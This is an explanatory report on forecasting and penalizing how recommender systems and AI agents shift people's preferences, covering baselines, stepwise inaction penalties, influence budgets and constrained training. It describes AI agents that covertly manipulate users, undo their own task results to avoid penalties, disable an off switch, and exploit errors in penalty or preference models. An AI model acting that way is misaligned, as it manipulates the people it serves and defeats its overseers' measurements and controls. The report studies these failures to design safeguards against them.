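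Searching transcripts for manipulative tactics is not a good substitute for predicting how preferences will change. Shen and colleagues tried several existing automated tests for manipulation and persuasion, and almost all of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. Similarly, Google DeepMind had earlier found that the number of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded.

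The same AI can also have very different effects in different products. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from an agent that secretly pushed a harmful view. Those who used an ordinary chat window moved an average of 15.3 points toward that view, with a standard deviation of 25. Those whose window labeled the agent's tactics as it used them moved 3.3 points. A forecast of this agent's effects would therefore have to account for the interface. The labels came from the agent's own record of its plans, which a company would not normally have for someone else's system. When a language model tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human readers.

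The software in that experiment offered people topics on which their agreement and confidence had started lowest. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, which could explain some of the increase in both groups. The experiment had no group that answered twice without talking to the agent, so the 12-point difference between the groups is sounder evidence than either increase alone.

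All of these ratings concern beliefs, which participants reported within minutes of the conversation, and not lasting changes in what they wanted.

### Why asking people is not enough

Users' own reports, which would be the simplest way to detect influence, were unreliable in the same experiment. Participants who saw no labels rated the agent's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 on average, although it was working against them. Those who saw the labels rated them at 3.51. Confidence was not a reliable sign of influence either, since it rose by about 11 points in both groups even though one group's beliefs had moved much further.

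Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, compared what people said about an AI adviser with what they did after talking to it. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with the AI, and then rank the companies again. The researchers rotated which of the six possible orders the AI argued for, so participants who moved toward that order were not simply recognizing better advice. For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their job, age, income and values, while using the same evidence about the companies.

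Of the participants who heard these tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The two groups did not detectably differ in seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, intelligence and answer quality. People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest toward its ranking, even though they judged its advice less correct.

Participants who heard tailored arguments rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7, against 4.46 for the others. Self-reports therefore partly captured the effect, but this depended on how the question was worded. A company that asked its users whether they trusted the AI or liked its answers would have missed the effect.

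The choice of behavioral measure also mattered. Tailoring clearly changed the rankings, but it had no detectable effect on the sliders from 0 to 100 that participants used to show how likely they were to invest in each company. Rahman and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion about the AI's influence if they had recorded only the sliders. A company that logs only one kind of choice could miss its system's influence in the same way.

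## Measuring a shift against a baseline

A forecast of a reader's future preferences doesn't show how much of the change a feed would cause. For that, a designer needs a baseline and a way to turn the gap between the forecast and the baseline into a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as separate choices. Their subject was *side effects*, meaning the damage an AI system does while pursuing a goal that leaves out the thing it damages. An example is a robot that breaks a vase because it is hurrying across a room. At each step, their system receives

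r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A shift penalty has the same form, with a person's preferences in place of the vase.

### Four baselines for one reader

In the first section's example, the news reader's share of sensational picks rose from 10% in January to 60% in June, while similar readers who saw random headlines reached 25%. Suppose also that she would have reached 20% without the app, and 5% if a human editor had chosen her front page. The table compares her with a second reader, who has the same four baselines but ends at 15%.

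| Baseline | Share of sensational picks in June under the baseline | Induced shift if the reader ends at 60% | Induced shift if the reader ends at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her January preferences | 10% | +50 points | +5 points |
| Random headlines | 25% | +35 points | −10 points |
| No app | 20% | +40 points | −5 points |
| A human editor | 5% | +55 points | +10 points |

The reader who ends at 60% has moved a long way by any of these baselines. The app pushed the reader who ends at 15% toward crime stories by some baselines and away from them by others.

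**Initial preferences** are the simplest baseline, because the designer only has to estimate where the person began. Carroll and colleagues, who tried it in 2022, call it "very crude". It counts every change as a shift, including those from growing older or learning something, so a system that minimized the measured shift would try to keep people as they are. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob to show how this baseline can fail. An AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system first measures his preferences after his conversion, and he later recovers by chance, the policy that scores best by his initial preferences converts him again. Measuring again from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob would ask to stay as he is. The baseline also misses any harm done before the measurement, so a feed that keeps a compulsive reader compulsive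 would register as causing no shift.

Using **a random recommender** as the baseline allows for some change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences a person would develop if she could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes changed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random recommendations instead. This removes the influence of the recommender's choices but not the influence of what is in the catalogue. If publishers mostly supply crime stories, random headlines will mostly be about crime, and a feed that makes readers as fond of crime stories as random headlines would will not be penalized.

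Their simulation avoided this problem by spreading content evenly, but the random recommender still wasn't neutral. Under it, users who started near 130° on the circle of preferences drifted toward 80°, while recommenders trained for engagement pushed them toward 270°. Nothing in the simulation suggests that 80° is better for users than 130°, yet a recommender that left everyone at 130° would count as having shifted them when measured against the random baseline.

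This baseline also flags changes that people want. A listener might install a music app to get into jazz, and random songs would seldom bring about that change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes this objection and argues that a designer can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning what users want their preferences to become.

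Carroll and colleagues (2024) use an inactive system as the baseline, comparing a policy with one that always does nothing. They acknowledge that "nothing" is hard to define in practice. For a news app, it could mean a blank page, a list of stories in order of publication, or a world in which nobody built the app. These would affect the reader differently. A blank page, for example, might lead her to open a rival app with more coverage of murder trials. If someone already depends on a companion chatbot, its sudden silence could change him more than another month of conversation.

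Comparing with inaction also means that harm goes unpenalized if it would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving a car on a winding road. If the system did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill, so the system gets no penalty for spilling coffee as it drives. By this measure, a betting app causes no shift if it leads a gambler into a relapse he would have had anyway, but an app that helps him quit causes a large one. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Such a baseline also requires people whom the system doesn't affect, and there would be none if an enforcer had authority over everyone.

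**A trusted reference** avoids some of these problems. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for educational software may be a human tutor. If a program gave a pupil the same love of poetry that a good tutor would, its shift would be zero. However, this measure would pass a program that also copied the tutor's habit of steering girls away from physics, and it would flag one that taught better than any tutor. The designer would also need records of similar pupils with human tutors, and somebody would have to approve the tutors.

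Designers have to estimate whichever baseline they choose, and any error in the estimate carries over into the measured shift. If the estimate is that readers who see random headlines reach 25%, but they actually reach 35%, then the app's influence on a reader who ends at 60% is 25 points, not 35. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues have the same problem because they also need a baseline.

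### When the comparison starts

A designer who compares a system with inaction also has to decide when the inaction begins. It could begin when the person first uses the system, or at the system's most recent action. Researchers studying side effects have tested both options, as well as using the starting state as the baseline, in *gridworlds*, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

In one gridworld built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish toward a hungry customer while an AI agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal equally fast without touching the dish. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, agents using either of the paper's two main distance measures took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating it would change the world irreversibly. A feed penalized for any departure from a reader's initial preferences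 would have a similar incentive to counteract the influence of her friends and teachers.

Comparing with inaction from the start solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem, which the researchers demonstrated with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. A tutoring program could do the same. If it earned a reward when a pupil passed an exam, and then incurred a penalty for as long as he went on enjoying the subject, it would gain by putting him off the subject after the exam.

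*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the result of the agent's action at each step with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, and the penalty for inaction is always zero. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline left both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

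The two papers measure distance differently. Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability*, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. Turner and colleagues use *attainable utility*. They give the agent a set of extra goals and define the penalty for action a in state s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. This measure counts gains as well as losses, because an agent penalized only for losses could disable its own off switch without penalty.

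Both measures also depend on the size of an effect. Krakovna and colleagues tested a simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, which gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. The 2024 definition of influence by Carroll and colleagues has a similar limitation. It counts any change a policy makes to the probabilities of a person's possible future preferences as influence, so it doesn't distinguish a slight nudge from a complete conversion.

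### How slow drift gets through

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because people respond to what an agent does, and they wanted the baseline to allow for those responses. That makes sense for a penalty meant to protect objects such as vases. But if the penalty is meant to protect preferences, the designer wants to measure the person's response, and after one step the stepwise baseline includes that response, so the penalty no longer counts it.

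Suppose a feed moves a reader one point a day toward sensational news, and each point brings 0.02 extra clicks a day from then on. The designer sets the penalty at one click per point of measured shift. Under the stepwise baseline, each point is penalized only once, and its extra clicks make up for the penalty after 50 days. By then the reader has moved 50 points, though the measured shift on any one day is a single point. If the designer also ignores shifts of less than two points as noise, the drift incurs no penalty. If the baseline were inaction from the start, each point would incur a one-click penalty every day and bring only 0.02 extra clicks, so the feed would have no incentive to move her. Raising the stepwise penalty only delays the problem, because the penalty applies once and the extra clicks continue for as long as she uses the feed.

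The simplest stepwise comparison also misses effects that take time to appear. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step should carry a large penalty, 250 with their settings. But an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so the measured difference between acting and waiting is only 1. A feed has much the same problem if skipping a headline today makes little difference because it can show the headline tomorrow.

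The usual remedy is to compare two predicted futures, one in which the agent does nothing after its latest action and one in which it skips that action too. For a feed, this requires accurate forecasts of a person's preferences, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their gridworlds.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a problem with the stepwise baseline that remains even when predictions are perfect. In one of the post's examples, an agent drives toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty and braking probably does. Likewise, if a feed has started a habit that now grows by itself, the stepwise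 baseline treats further growth as the default and penalizes the feed for helping the reader break the habit. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, adds that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, meaning that the plan an agent prefers at the start may not be the one it prefers later.

Vika favors a baseline of inaction from the start, with a reward that continues as long as the task stays done. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back, and a tutoring program would lose reward if the pupil lost his new skill. If designers can't write such a reward, they could restart the comparison each time the agent earns a reward, provided rewards are rare. But a feed earns a reward with every click, so restarting each time would be very close to using the stepwise baseline.

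The stepwise baseline does have a practical advantage for preferences. A company can estimate fairly well how a reader would differ tomorrow if it changed today's headlines. After she has used the app for two years, the company is largely guessing at what she would be like without it.

### The 2022 distance and its blind spot

Carroll and colleagues measure distance through the items a person chooses. In their 2022 paper, the distance between her preferences under a new policy and her preferences under a safe baseline is

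D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ], summed over the steps t.

Here xₜ is the item she chooses at step t under the new policy, uₜ is her list of preferences under that policy, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the list she would have had under the baseline. E is the average over everything uncertain. D is zero if she would have valued the items she chose just as highly with her baseline preferences.

In their simulation, this gave a sensible ranking. Users of the recommender trained for long-run engagement valued the items they chose at 7.49 in total, compared with −1.09 for the random baseline, so D was 8.58. For a recommender trained only on the next click, the totals were 5.71 and 2.01, so D was 3.70.

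But D can also be zero when a person's preferences have changed completely. Suppose the first number in each list stands for dry reporting and the second for sensation. Under the baseline, a reader's preferences would have stayed at (1, 0), meaning she cared only about dry reporting. Under the new feed they have become (0, 1), so she cares only about sensation. She opens a sober court report on a murder trial, which counts as (0.7, 0.7). Its value to her now is 0.7 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. With her safe preferences, it would have been 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.7, so the measured distance is zero.

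The change would appear as soon as she opened a purely sensational story, (0, 1), which is worth 1 to her now and would have been worth 0 without the change. But the feed controls what she sees, so a policy trained with this measure could show her mostly mixed stories while her tastes changed, then purely sensational ones after the period in which training counts the penalty.

D can also be negative, unlike a true distance. If the feed shows the changed reader only dry reporting, (1, 0), each story is worth 0 to her now and would have been worth 1 before, so each choice adds −1 to D. A penalty based on D would then become a bonus. This happened to a small extent in the simulation. Users of one recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained with the penalty valued their choices at 5.28 but would have valued them at 6.21 with their initial preferences, so D relative to those preferences was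 −0.93.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how this could harm someone. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI system that pushes him into poetry and keeps him there changes his preferences a great deal. Yet it serves his initial preferences well, and D is negative because he now dislikes what he once wanted.

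Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. One option is to score a fixed set of test items, instead of the items the feed led the reader to choose, and add up the absolute differences. With one purely dry headline and one purely sensational one, her change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2. Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing people's choices in a fixed situation, such as on the same neutral page, when their preferences are hidden.

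The test items have to cover the tastes that matter, since a page without political stories won't reveal a political shift. The experiments by Turner and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because as few as five randomly generated goals made an agent avoid a side effect that none of the goals described. No one knows whether a few random headlines would work as well for people's tastes.

### A budget for influence

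A penalty lets a system cause a large shift if the reward is large enough. Kanwal and Tran propose a hard limit instead. They define the gap between a policy π and a baseline policy π₀ at step t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]),

where θₜ is the person's preferences, E is again an average and d is any suitable distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, where B is the *influence budget* for the whole period.
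- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, where δ is the per-step limit.

Suppose the budget B is 100 and δ is 5. A feed moves a reader one point further from the baseline each day until the gap reaches five points, then holds her there. The daily gaps add up to 15 after five days and exactly 100 after 22. From day 23, the feed can stay within the budget only if she is back at the baseline, so the slow drift that passed the stepwise comparison would fail here.

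The same arithmetic limits lasting changes, including good ones. Over a year, a budget of 100 allows a constant gap of only about 0.27 points (100/365), and less over a longer period. A tutoring program that gave a pupil a lifelong love of poetry would eventually exceed any fixed budget. It could avoid this by reversing the change, as the agent did with the vase.

Kanwal and Tran's per-step limit caps how far the person can be from the baseline at any time, because Δ(t) is the whole gap at step t, including what built up earlier. They intend the limit to control the speed of change, but a feed could still move her the full five points in one day. To prevent that, designers would need a separate limit on how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

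They leave the values of B and δ open. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a paper on side effects, offers one way to set such values from experience. It adjusts the weight of the attainable-utility penalty while the system is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A designer might adjust an influence budget in the same way, but someone would have to recognize the undesirable outcomes soon after they happened, and a change in what people want may take months to show.

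### When the average hides polarization

The formula for Δ(t) averages people's preferences before measuring the distance, so opposite shifts can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 readers of a political feed would all have stayed at 0 on a left-to-right scale, but the feed moves 500 of them to +1 and 500 to −1. The average is still 0, so Δ(t) is zero and the feed has used none of its budget, even though it has split its audience in two. The same can happen with one reader if the average covers her possible futures and the feed is equally likely to push her either way.

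Kanwal and Tran mention two distances for comparing whole distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1, because each reader has to move one point. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how easily an observer could tell which distribution a randomly chosen reader came from. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is also 1.

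Using one of these as d does not solve the problem, because the formula averages readers' preferences before applying d. If the chance of choosing a left-wing story rises from 50% to 90% for half the readers and falls from 50% to 10% for the other half, the average is still 50%, so any distance between the averages is zero. The designer has to skip the averaging and compare the distribution of readers' preferences under the feed with the distribution under the baseline.

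The two distances also respond differently to the size of a shift. If the feed had moved its readers only to +0.1 and −0.1, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would still be 1, because nobody would remain at exactly 0. Real opinions are more spread out and overlap more, so the contrast would be less extreme. The Wasserstein distance requires a meaningful distance between preferences, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence needs only categories, such as which party a reader supports.

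Both can still miss a change if readers swap positions. Suppose half the readers would have stayed at +1 and half at −1, and the feed converts each side to the other's view. Everyone has moved two points, but the overall distribution is unchanged. The 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues covers this case because it compares whole paths of preferences, including where each person started. A designer could apply the Wasserstein distance to those paths. In the table, a path is a reader's position before and after using the feed.

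| Measure | All readers move from 0 to +1 | Half move to +1, half to −1 | Readers at +1 and −1 trade places | Data needed from the feed group and the baseline group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 1 | 0 | 0 | An average for each group |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 | 1 | 0 | The share of each group with each preference |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 0 | The same shares, and a meaningful scale |
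| Wasserstein distance between paths | 1 | 1 | 2 | Repeated measurements of the same people, and a meaningful scale |

A company could collect all of these data by assigning readers at random to the feed or to the baseline. It would need larger groups than it would to compare averages, especially if it tracked many preferences at once, because few readers would share any particular combination. Two samples from the same population also differ slightly by chance, so the company should split the baseline group at random, measure the distance between the halves, and treat a similar distance between the feed group and the baseline group as noise.

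Another way to detect polarization is to compare each reader with her own baseline and then average the results, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022. But no experiment can show how the same reader would have changed both with the feed and without it, so a company that wants a separate figure for each reader has to estimate the change it can't observe with a model.

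## Training a system with a penalty on preference change

A designer who can forecast a preference shift and measure it against a baseline can add that measurement to training as a penalty, so that a policy scores lower when it moves people away from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 paper on recommender systems. Their experiment, which used only simulated users, remains the main evidence on how a shift penalty behaves.

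### The penalized objective

The starting point is engagement, meaning the value a user places on the item she chooses. From this, Carroll and colleagues subtract her distance D from two baselines, her initial preferences and her natural ones. D already contains engagement, because it compares how much she values her choices now with how much she would have valued them under the baseline. After collecting terms, the system has to maximize

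Σ E[xₜ · uₜ + w₁(xₜ · u₀) + w₂(xₜ · uₜⁿᵃᵗ)], summed over the steps t.

- xₜ · uₜ is current engagement, the value of the chosen item xₜ by the preferences the user has now.
- xₜ · u₀ is the value of the same item by the preferences she began with.
- xₜ · uₜⁿᵃᵗ is its value by the preferences she would have had by now with a random recommender.
- w₁ and w₂ set how much the last two terms count compared with current engagement.

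If the two original penalties have weights ν₁ and ν₂, then w₁ = ν₁ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and w₂ = ν₂ / (1 − ν₁ − ν₂). Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally, so the penalty for each baseline had a weight of one third. ν₁ and ν₂ must add to less than 1. At exactly 1, current engagement drops out of the objective, and above 1 the system loses score for giving people what they now want.

A hypothetical news reader starts with a taste only for dry reporting, (1, 0), and would naturally drift to (0.8, 0.6), but the feed converts her to pure sensation, (0, 1). Each story's score adds its match with her current, original and naturally drifted tastes. A sensational story now scores 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6, a dry report scores 0 + 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and a mixed story, (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.98 = 2.38. If she had kept her original taste, a dry report would have scored 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8.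 Converting her therefore lowers the score the feed can reach, whereas a feed scored on engagement alone could get 1 per story whether or not it converted her.

### Results with the true dynamics

The simulated users were the same as in the forecasting test. Their choices are less random in two regions, around 80° and 270°. These regions act as *attractors*, meaning that users drift toward them or a recommender can push users there to increase engagement. β peaks at 1 in the first region and at 4 in the second, so a feed can get more engagement from users near 270° than from those near 80°.

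At each step, the recommender picked one of six mixes of content. Carroll and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They first trained it on the "real" simulated users and scored it with the true rules of preference change. The scores are averages over 1,000 sessions, with standard errors below 0.1.

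| Value of the items users chose | Next click only, no penalty | Long run, no penalty | Next click only, with penalty | Long run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender scored highest on engagement and lowest on every other measure. Its users ended up choosing items whose value by their initial preferences was about zero (−0.08). With the penalty, that value rose to 6.21, and the value by natural preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57.

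Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", but few companies would agree. The loss is only 8% compared with a feed trained for the next click without a penalty, so the size of the loss depends on what the company would otherwise run. Adding the penalty to next-click training raised every score in the table, including engagement. Carroll and colleagues give that result little weight because a policy that never plans ahead optimizes the penalized objective somewhat arbitrarily.

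Penalized training maximizes the same sum that appears in the last row, so the penalized recommender's win there is mainly evidence that PPO optimized that sum successfully. Plots of users' preferences offer some separate support, since the preferences stayed closer to the initial and natural ones. A stricter test would have used a measure that was not part of training, such as a fixed set of test items. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and not every real setting will have that property.

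### Results with the learned model

A company can't see its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training inside their learned preference model and also used that model to score the policies. In the next table, which covers the long-run recommenders, each cell gives the true value followed by the model's forecast.

| Where the policy was trained | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
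|---|---|---|---|---|
| True users, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| True users, with penalty | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Learned model, with penalty | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

(The sums in both tables are the published ones, and a few differ from the total of their parts by 0.02 or 0.03.)

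The penalty worked almost as well when the policy was trained in the learned model. That policy reached a true sum of 15.52, about 3% below the one trained on true users, and lost 14% of engagement rather than 30%.

As described earlier, the model's forecasts ranked the penalized policies above the unpenalized ones but made the latter look better than they were. For the policy in the first row, the true distance from the natural baseline was 8.58, but the model's estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53. A penalty calculated with this model would have counted only about 41% of the shift.

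### Soft penalties and hard limits

Under the penalized objective, a system can still shift people's preferences if the gain in engagement outweighs the penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that such an objective is the wrong default for any requirement meant to be non-negotiable, and that designers should instead state a limit and train the system to meet it.

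One of their examples, adapted to a feed, has a dial that runs from 0° to 90°. At a setting of x, the feed loses a fraction cos x of its possible clicks and shifts its readers' preferences by sin x. If the designer can accept a shift of up to 0.5, the best setting is 30°, where the feed loses 87% of its possible clicks. With a penalty of weight c, the feed instead minimizes cos x + c sin x. Between the ends of the dial, this total is always higher than at one or both ends, so no weight puts the minimum at 30°. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the feed shifts readers as far as it can. For any c above 1, it is at 0°, where the feed gets no clicks.

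Real training problems may behave better than this one, but a designer can't tell in advance. In practice, designers look for a good weight by trial and error, and every trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to make a neural network drop the required half of its connections. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) had already warned of the same jump in side-effect penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from a system that does nothing to a harmful one.

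The penalty weight is also easy to lower without anyone noticing, because the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a stated limit on preference change is a visible decision, and an outsider can check whether the system stays within the limit.

The *Lagrangian* method trains toward a limit by adjusting the weight automatically. After each update, the new weight is

max(0, λ + η(shift − limit)),

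where λ is the old weight and η is a step size. The weight grows while the system is over the limit and shrinks when it has room to spare. On the dial problem, with some damping to stop the weight from oscillating, this method found the right setting for every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried. They concede that such problems can be hard to solve, and that a system can meet a limit on its training data and break it with new people.

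A limit is also only as reliable as the measurement used to enforce it. If Carroll and colleagues had allowed a distance of at most 4 from the natural baseline, the unpenalized long-run recommender would have passed on the learned model's estimate of 3.53, even though its actual distance was 8.58.

The strictest version, in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, maximizes real-time reward on the condition that people's preferences follow exactly the same distribution of paths as they would if the system did nothing. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this rule. The paper also considers scoring actions by people's natural preferences without this condition, much as the last term of the 2022 objective does. That version still pushes Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one, into poetry, because he would want to become a poet even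 if the system did nothing.

The influence budget of Kanwal and Tran lies between these two, since it allows shifts up to a limit. The best form for a designer depends on what is at stake. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for goals that are a matter of degree. Limiting changes to a reader's taste in headlines is probably such a goal, but keeping a system from drawing a recovering addict back to drugs is not.

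### Exploiting errors in the preference model

A penalized system doesn't have to leave people alone to avoid the penalty. It can also find actions whose effects the preference model underestimates.

Suppose a feed can arrange its headlines in 100 ways, each of which moves readers by 10 points, and a model estimates these shifts with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will average about 2.5 points. Training favours that arrangement because it has the smallest penalty, but it still moves readers by 10 points. With 10,000 arrangements, the lowest estimate averages about −1.6, so the feed would appear to move readers slightly in the opposite direction. A more capable optimizer searches more widely and so finds larger underestimates.

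This did not happen in the 2022 experiment, where the penalized policy trained in the learned model actually scored slightly higher (15.52) than that model's forecast (15.15). However, the recommender had only six possible mixes to search through, far fewer options than a language model, which can write almost anything.

Developers of language models already face this problem when they train against a learned model of human approval. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a second penalty that grows as the trained model's outputs become less like the original model's. For a feed, this penalty would keep the new policy close to the behavior in the logs, where the preference model has plenty of data. But it measures change in what the system shows, and a small change in output can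 have a large effect on a person.

Another remedy is a *margin for uncertainty*, which treats each shift as somewhat larger than the forecast. If a company had subtracted 3.14 from every forecast of value by natural preferences in the second table, the two unpenalized policies would have scored −1.09 and −1.66 and the two penalized ones 0.74 and 1.27, so a threshold of zero would have separated them correctly. But 3.14 is the model's actual error on the first policy, and calculating it required the true preferences. On the penalized policies, the model was off by at most 0.69. A sensible margin would have to widen as a policy departs from the logs, and there is least data there for estimating how much. A company could train several models and use their disagreement as the margin, but this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as models trained on the same logs often do.

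A company could therefore train with one model and check the result with an independent one, perhaps a language model that plays the users. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing what a simulated user experiences can also change who the user is. For instance, if a language model plays a person whose feed is full of murder trials, it may start to portray someone older or more anxious, and the comparison with the baseline is then between different people. To detect this, they ask the simulated users about things that the experience could not have altered. If those answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated population has drifted. Specifying more of each user's background in advance substantially reduced the bias.

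*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found a similar fault in simulated users with stated preferences. Even when instructed to be neutral, the models changed choices that should have stayed the same, while correctly reporting that they were neutral. A shift penalty depends on small differences between two conditions, so a simulator like this could create a false shift or hide a real one.

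### Influence through channels nobody measures

A penalty covers only the changes the designer chose to represent. Suppose the news reader opens two of ten headlines at breakfast and four of ten at eleven at night, when she is tired. The feed learns to send its alerts late, and after a few months she does most of her reading in bed and her clicks have doubled. If she were shown a neutral page at breakfast in January and again in June, her choices would reveal the same tastes, so the penalty is zero, although the app has changed her evenings and perhaps her sleep.

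The natural response is to measure more. Kanwal and Tran's framework gives a person's beliefs their own variable and requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average, from one step to the next. It also separates what the system does from how the product presents it, because designers usually control the presentation. A system under these rules could not stay within its influence budget by feeding people falsehoods instead. The rules would still not prevent the alerts at eleven unless someone had included them in the measurements.

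Such lists tend to grow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a training run on counselling conversations in which the number of penalties had reached 13 by step 195. These included penalties for over-elaborating a simple plan the user had already stated, giving replies unrelated to what the user had just said, and turning a conversation into a numbered worksheet. That list would have been hard to write before training began.

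A penalty that measures only the size of a change can also favour a small harmful change over a large harmless one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It picks the reaction that produces the least waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste but only harmless gases. Likewise, a feed might give a reader a small but harmful distrust of her neighbours rather than a large new enthusiasm for gardening. Raising the weight of the penalty would not help, because the distrust is the smaller shift and would still be penalized less.

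### Pushing people back to the forecast

In the previous section's example of offsetting, an agent rescued a vase for a reward and then put it back. A further danger with people is that a system scored on outcomes gains by undoing changes it did not cause, if the forecast left them out.

A reader wants budget news, (1, 0), and the model expects her to keep wanting it. Then the local factory closes, she loses her job, and she wants news about unions and retraining instead, (0, 1). The penalized feed scores each story against her current, original and predicted interests, with equal weights. A retraining story scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while a budget story scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If enough budget stories bring back her old interests, each one scores 3. A feed trained only for engagement would have shown her the retraining stories.

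The remedy is to update the counterfactual, so that the natural term uses a forecast of what she would want after the closure but without the app. That forecast is now (0, 1), and a retraining story earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A budget story earns 1, or at most 2 if the feed succeeds in changing her preferences back, so the feed no longer gains by trying to change them. The initial-preference term still favors her old preferences, so any weight on it works against legitimate change.

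Updating requires somebody to know what happened. A factory closure affects a whole town, so its effect would also show up among readers given a random feed. An illness, a divorce or a good book affects one person, and the system may detect only that her clicks have changed. Updating also requires someone to decide which events came from outside. If she first read about a protest movement in the app and then joined it, treating her membership as an outside event would exempt any influence the app had from the penalty.

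The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for offsetting, but it also gives a system no incentive to undo harm it has set in motion. For example, a feed that had spread a false rumour would gain nothing by correcting it.

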